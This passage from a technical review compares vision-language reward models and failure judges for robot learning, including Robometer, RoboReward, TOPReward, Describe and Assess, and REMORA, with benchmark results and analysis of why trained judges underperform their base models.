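Robometer is designed to learn from failed recordings that nobody has graded. It is hard to say how far a robot has got after it drops a cup, but easy to say that a successful attempt was better. Liang and colleagues therefore trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL with three goals at once:

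loss = progress loss + success loss + preference loss

The progress loss uses the same targets as ReWiND, which rise steadily with time in a successful recording. The success loss trains it to recognise the end of the task. For the preference loss, the model receives two recordings and has to pick the one that follows the instruction better:

preference loss = −ln P(the model picks the better recording)

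The pairs come from more than a million recordings of 21 types of robot and of people. A pair may contain:

- two attempts at the same task, one better than the other
- a recording of the requested task and one of a different task
- part of a successful recording, and a version that runs forwards and then backwards

When Robometer serves as a reward model, it scores one recording at a time, so the comparisons can help only through the parts of the network that all three goals share. Liang and colleagues measured the effect on 976 recordings from three institutions that none of the models in their comparison had trained on:

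| Training | Value-order correlation | Kendall's τ | Average score gap, success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress and success only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, but no failed recordings | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed recordings | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.31 means the model orders 66% of pairs correctly, and 0.64 means 82%. The value-order correlation hardly changed, so a developer who relied on it would have missed the improvement.

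RoboReward 8B had a τ of 0.47 on the same recordings. Robometer reached 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data, which suggests that the comparisons and the larger collection both helped.

The gains carried over to policy training. On a real robot arm, a policy that started at 20% success reached 85% with Robometer's rewards and 55% with rewards from the 4-billion-parameter RoboReward. On a two-stage task, the policy reached 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. Each figure comes from 20 attempts. RoboReward often gave its top score when the robot had picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

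Robometer has a similar weakness. Luo and colleagues found that training a robot on its scores made the robot open the wrong drawer more often. The choice of training pairs may be partly responsible, though nobody has tested this. Recordings of two different tasks usually look very different, so comparing them can teach a model to tell opening a drawer from picking up a cup, but not to tell the right drawer from the wrong one. In simulation, putting the other objects back and re-rendering the images removed the fault.

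### Why do trained judges lose to the models they started from?

Navasardyan and colleagues compared five specialised failure detectors with their base models, the general VLMs from which their developers had trained them. Each pair received the same prompt and the same images. The scores are mean balanced accuracy on FailBench:

| Specialist | Base model | Specialist's score | Base model's score |
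|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | InternVL3-8B | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward 8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | PaliGemma2-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

The differences for Guardian and FailSense are too small to be meaningful, and FailSense's base model performed at chance. But RoboReward lost almost 6 points and ViFailback almost 9. RoboReward's drop seems hard to reconcile with its first place on its own benchmark.

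Unfamiliar data partly explains why RoboReward scores below its base model on FailBench. On the two datasets close to its training data, from RoboArena and RoboRewardBench, RoboReward averages 0.700, about the same as the base model's 0.695. On the other eleven, it averages 0.604, compared with 0.672 for the base model. The pattern is clearer for Guardian, which beats its base model by 16 and 29 points on the two datasets from its own collection but falls behind it on the rest.

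The direction-of-time model from Han and colleagues and Chen's RoboJev likewise improved mainly on what they had trained for.

Unfamiliar data doesn't explain why RoboReward gained nothing on clips from its own benchmark, where it and its base model both score 0.710. **The form of the answer** may matter here. A yes-or-no verdict depends only on which side of a cut-off the score falls. Suppose a success deserves a 5 and a failure a 2:

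| Judge | Score for the success | Score for the failure | Mean absolute error | Verdicts, if only a 5 counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 1.0 | both right |
| B | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | rejects the success |

Judge B has half the error of judge A but gives a worse verdict. Most of RoboReward's errors on FailBench are rejected successes, as we would expect if this explanation is right. The choice of clips could also hide an improvement. FailBench includes only 100 clips from RoboRewardBench, none with a true score of 1, so it doesn't test whether training made RoboReward better at recognising complete failures.

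A third possibility is that the models **overfit to one method of creating failure examples**. Training on RoboReward's artificial failures helped on other artificial failures but not on RoboArena, and Guardian's biggest gain was on edited recordings. But Guardian also gained 16 points on natural failures, so it must have learned more than how to spot editing. ViFailback and RoboFAC have a simpler problem, which is that they label almost everything a failure.

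Narrow training data is probably the main cause for Guardian and may be for RoboReward too. Separating the explanations would require training copies of one model on natural and edited failures from the same scenes and testing each copy with both kinds of answer.

FailBench doesn't show that all training on robot data is harmful. It didn't test Robometer, which has done fairly well in other groups' tests. On a set of new tasks from Memmel and colleagues, Robometer had a τ of 0.56, compared with 0.43 for RoboReward and 0.44 for Gemini 3 Flash with a plain prompt.

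Robometer also adapts well to a new collection. Training on the RoboFAC recordings raised its τ on that collection from 0.44 to 0.80, while an ordinary Qwen3-VL with the same training reached only 0.10. The training needs a single graphics processor, so it is practical for a developer who has labelled recordings of the intended robot.

### Putting real failures in the prompt

A developer can also show a judge some failures without retraining it. Tian and colleagues tested this with GVL, the method that asks GPT-5 to give each frame a value, and added three kinds of information to the prompt:

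1. A written list of common failures for the task. A language model wrote it from comments by RoboArena's evaluators.
2. The same list with images from real failed attempts.
3. The list and images, with a reward for each time step of the failed attempt.

The written list alone made little or no difference. Adding images raised the accuracy of GVL's rankings by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking up and pushing objects, where failures are easy to see. On pouring and tool use, the images weren't enough, but the step-by-step rewards improved accuracy by about 10%.

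The written list failed, so GPT-5 wasn't merely unaware of what could go wrong. Tian and colleagues conclude that VLMs have trouble connecting a written criterion with what a particular robot does in front of a particular camera.

The step-by-step rewards came from GVL rather than from people. For a pair of attempts that a person had compared, the group ran GVL ten times and kept a set of rewards that ranked the two attempts as the person had. Even if GVL ranked the pair at random, at least one of ten independent runs would match the person's ranking 99.9% of the time, so a match is weak evidence that the rewards fall at the right moment. But the rewards did help on the hardest tasks, so they probably contained some useful information.

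This remedy addresses the shortage of failures, and it works with models that a developer can't retrain. It makes every prompt longer and requires failed attempts at the task, and the most effective version also requires human preferences. The group tested it only on RoboArena rankings from one prompting method and didn't train a policy with the improved rewards.

### Reading the model's probabilities

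Some models may judge a video better than their written scores suggest. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, suspected that open VLMs understand the videos but are bad at expressing progress as a number. (This is a different group from the one behind SWE-Game.) Their method shows the model the video up to frame *t*, states that the robot completes the task, and asks whether this is true. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the word "True":

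*r*ₜ = ln P("True" | video up to frame *t*, instruction)

In this method, the model never writes a number. Using Qwen3-VL-8B, the method reached a value-order correlation of 0.94 on 497 successful recordings, compared with 0.32 under the GVL method, where the same model wrote down its estimates.

A judge can get a high value-order correlation by counting frames, so the group also paired 150 videos with instructions for other tasks. The score depends strongly on the instruction. With the mismatched instructions, the average reward fell from −1.68 to −5.04, which corresponds to a fall in probability from 19% to 0.6%.

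The method also did well at separating successes from failures. On 279 attempts by low-cost arms, a random success outscored a random failure 93.9% of the time with Qwen3-VL-8B and 96.5% with a larger Qwen model, compared with 93.0% for Robometer. For this test, the method's score combined how much more likely "True" became relative to "False" during the video with the answer to a separate yes-or-no question about the whole video.

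Other groups had much worse results with the plain version, with a τ of 0.13 on Liang and colleagues' recordings and 0.24 on the new tasks from Memmel and colleagues. The difference may be because the combined score is more reliable or because the low-cost arms are easier to judge. The good result on one group's recordings doesn't yet show that the method works for other robots.

TOPReward needs no training, but it requires one pass through the model for every point on the progress curve. It also needs access to the model's probabilities, which Gemini 3 doesn't provide. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it did worse than asking the model to write its estimates as numbers. Chen and colleagues think the chat format that Google's interface imposes may be partly responsible, because adding a chat format also worsened results with open models.

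The group also used the scores to train policies. They collected 50 demonstrations for each of six tasks and gave more weight to the moments when the reward rose. The policies earned 40.7 of 60 possible points, compared with 28.7 when every moment counted equally. This is a fairly safe use of a judge, since the policy only imitates people's demonstrations and can't search for behaviour that the judge scores too highly.

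#### A stricter threshold

Once a developer has a probability, raising the threshold for "success" is a cheap way to reduce false positives. In the earlier example of a weak policy that succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts, a stricter threshold might change the judge's verdicts as follows:

| Threshold | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Share of accepted attempts that succeeded | Balanced accuracy |
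|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 31% | 0.80 |
| Strict | 6 of 10 | 4.5 of 90 | 57% | 0.78 |

Balanced accuracy falls slightly, but the accepted attempts are much better examples to imitate. However, the policy has to make more attempts to produce the same number of accepted successes.

*VLAW* could use a stricter threshold because most of its attempts took place inside a video generator. The judge filters the data, so the policy learns only from attempts that the judge accepts. *VLAW* also trained the judge on labelled attempts by the real robot before using it as a filter. The complete system, in which the threshold is one of several parts, raised the policy's success rate by 39.2 percentage points, of which the generated attempts accounted for 11.6.

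A threshold helps only if the judge gives failures lower scores than successes. Where Robometer scored wrong-object failures above successes, a strict threshold would have made things worse by rejecting more of the successes than of the failures.

### Describing the video before scoring it

The experiment in which Memmel and colleagues hid the instruction from the describing model was a test of one part of their method, Describe and Assess. The full method has three steps:

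1. A VLM sees the video and the instruction, and lists the objects in the scene, including irrelevant ones.
2. The VLM receives the list and a few frames, typically eight, and describes what the robot does. It doesn't receive the instruction.
3. In a separate call, a model receives the instruction and the description. It writes down what success would look like and then scores each moment from 0 to 1.

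Comparing variants with and without the written success criterion shows how much it contributes. The figures are Kendall's τ for Gemini 3.7 Flash on Liang and colleagues' recordings:

| | No success criterion | Success criterion first |
|---|---|---|
| One step, with the instruction | 0.486 | 0.561 |
| Separate description, no object list | 0.343 | 0.457 |
| Separate description with object list | 0.546 | 0.626 |

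The criterion helped in every row. By itself, it provided about half of the total gain, and it needs no extra model call. The separate description with its object list added about another 0.06. (The paper's text gives larger gains than these figures support.) A developer who can't run the whole method could start by asking for a success criterion.

#### Tests on other data and on robots

On the group's own set of 54 recordings, Describe and Assess with Gemini 3 Flash had a τ of 0.67, compared with 0.44 for a plain prompt. It was also competitive on other groups' tests, although with Gemini 3 Flash, at least one of Robometer and RoboReward matched or beat it on each of their benchmarks. With GPT-6 Astra, it led all three benchmarks. On Liang and colleagues' recordings, it reached 0.71 with GPT-6 Astra and 0.73 with Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 0.64 for Robometer.

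The method improved weaker models more than GPT-6 Astra, so some of the lead on these benchmarks comes from the newest models' own strength. As models improve, the method's extra steps may help less.

Memmel and colleagues also trained real robots. In one task, an arm had to put fruit in a bowl but kept reaching for a toy ice cream cone, and succeeded in only 10% of attempts. Describe and Assess gave no reward for moving the cone, and the arm reached 100% success after about 90 minutes. With TOPReward's scores, it ended at 5%. This is good evidence that Describe and Assess can correct a wrong-object failure, at least when the objects look as different as a banana and a cone.

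The comparison with TOPReward is less informative about the two methods because Describe and Assess ran on Gemini 3 Flash and TOPReward ran on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. A comparison with a plain prompt to Gemini would have better measured the value of the extra steps.

In a second experiment, a two-armed robot learned to move a book from recordings of good, clumsy and failed attempts. When it only imitated the good and clumsy attempts, it succeeded 20% of the time. Using the rewards from Describe and Assess to favour the better actions raised the success rate to 100%.

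The written description can also help a language model correct a failed attempt. In a simulated test, a language model wrote a program to control a robot and could try again after a failure. It solved 40.6% of tasks when it knew only its earlier programs and whether they had worked, and 51.4% when it also received an explanation of what had gone wrong.

The method's main drawbacks are the expense and delay of several calls to a large model. It also loses whatever the description leaves out, since the scoring step works from text. A phrase such as "the peg is in the hole" could describe a fully inserted peg or one that stopped 2 mm short, so this remedy is unlikely to help much with contact.

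### Asking several judges

On FailBench, Navasardyan and colleagues' majority vote tripled the cost but scored only 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best model alone. The models' mistakes overlapped more than they would by chance. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma-4-31B-it were each wrong about a quarter of the time. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on ¼ × ¼ = 1/16 of attempts, and at least one would be wrong on 7/16. Both would therefore be wrong on 1/7, or 14%, of the attempts that at least one got wrong. The measured share was 27%, about twice as high.

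If three judges with balanced accuracies of 0.77, 0.75 and 0.69 made unrelated errors, a majority vote would reach about 0.83. The actual vote gained less than this because the models tended to fail on the same difficult clips, and voting can't add evidence that all of them miss. On assembly, the vote scored 0.55, below the best single model's 0.60. Cropping the video to the decisive region helped about as much as voting and needed only one extra model call. Where a program can read the state of a game or simulator, executable checks are still the better choice.

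### Learning from mistakes and recovery

Training a judge to infer progress from elapsed time does not teach it to lower its score when a robot drops something. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with ReSTEP, a collection of 3,156 recordings of a robot handling parcels or scanning and storing medicine bottles. In each recording, people marked the stages of the task and any frames where something went wrong.

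The target for training rises steadily during a stage, falls during an error and then rises again. If progress was increasing by α per frame and stood at *v* when an error of *L* frames began, it falls by

β = min(α, *v*/*L*)

per frame. Suppose a stage covers progress from 0.25 to 0.50 in 100 frames, so α = 0.0025. After 40 frames, progress is 0.35. If the robot then drops the bottle and takes 20 frames before it starts to recover, the target falls to 0.30. It has to rise by 0.005 per frame, twice the original rate, to reach 0.50 on time. A label based only on elapsed time would have reached 0.40 by the end of the error.

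The group's model, REMORA, keeps a small memory of what each camera has shown, because two stages of a task can look almost the same. It also predicts a probability for every level of progress instead of a single number. If progress could be either 0.2 or 0.8, averaging would give 0.5, which is wrong in both cases. REMORA instead uses the likely level closest to its previous estimate. The group reports that REMORA tracks progress more accurately and consistently than SARM, an earlier model that learns from task stages.

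An average over these recordings is a weak test of how a model handles mistakes, because mistakes are rare. They make up 3.1% of the labelled frames in the bottle task and less than 0.1% in the parcel task, so a model that ignored every mistake could still have a low average prediction error on parcels. Every recording also ends in success, so REMORA learns what a mistake followed by a repair looks like but gets no examples of attempts that fail for good.

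Extending this remedy takes a lot of labour, since people have to mark stages and errors for each new task. The size of the fall in progress is also set by convention rather than measured, and a dropped bottle may delay a robot much more than the formula implies. The work tests progress estimates for two tasks on one type of robot. Using REMORA's scores as rewards would show whether recognising these setbacks also helps a robot learn to avoid them.
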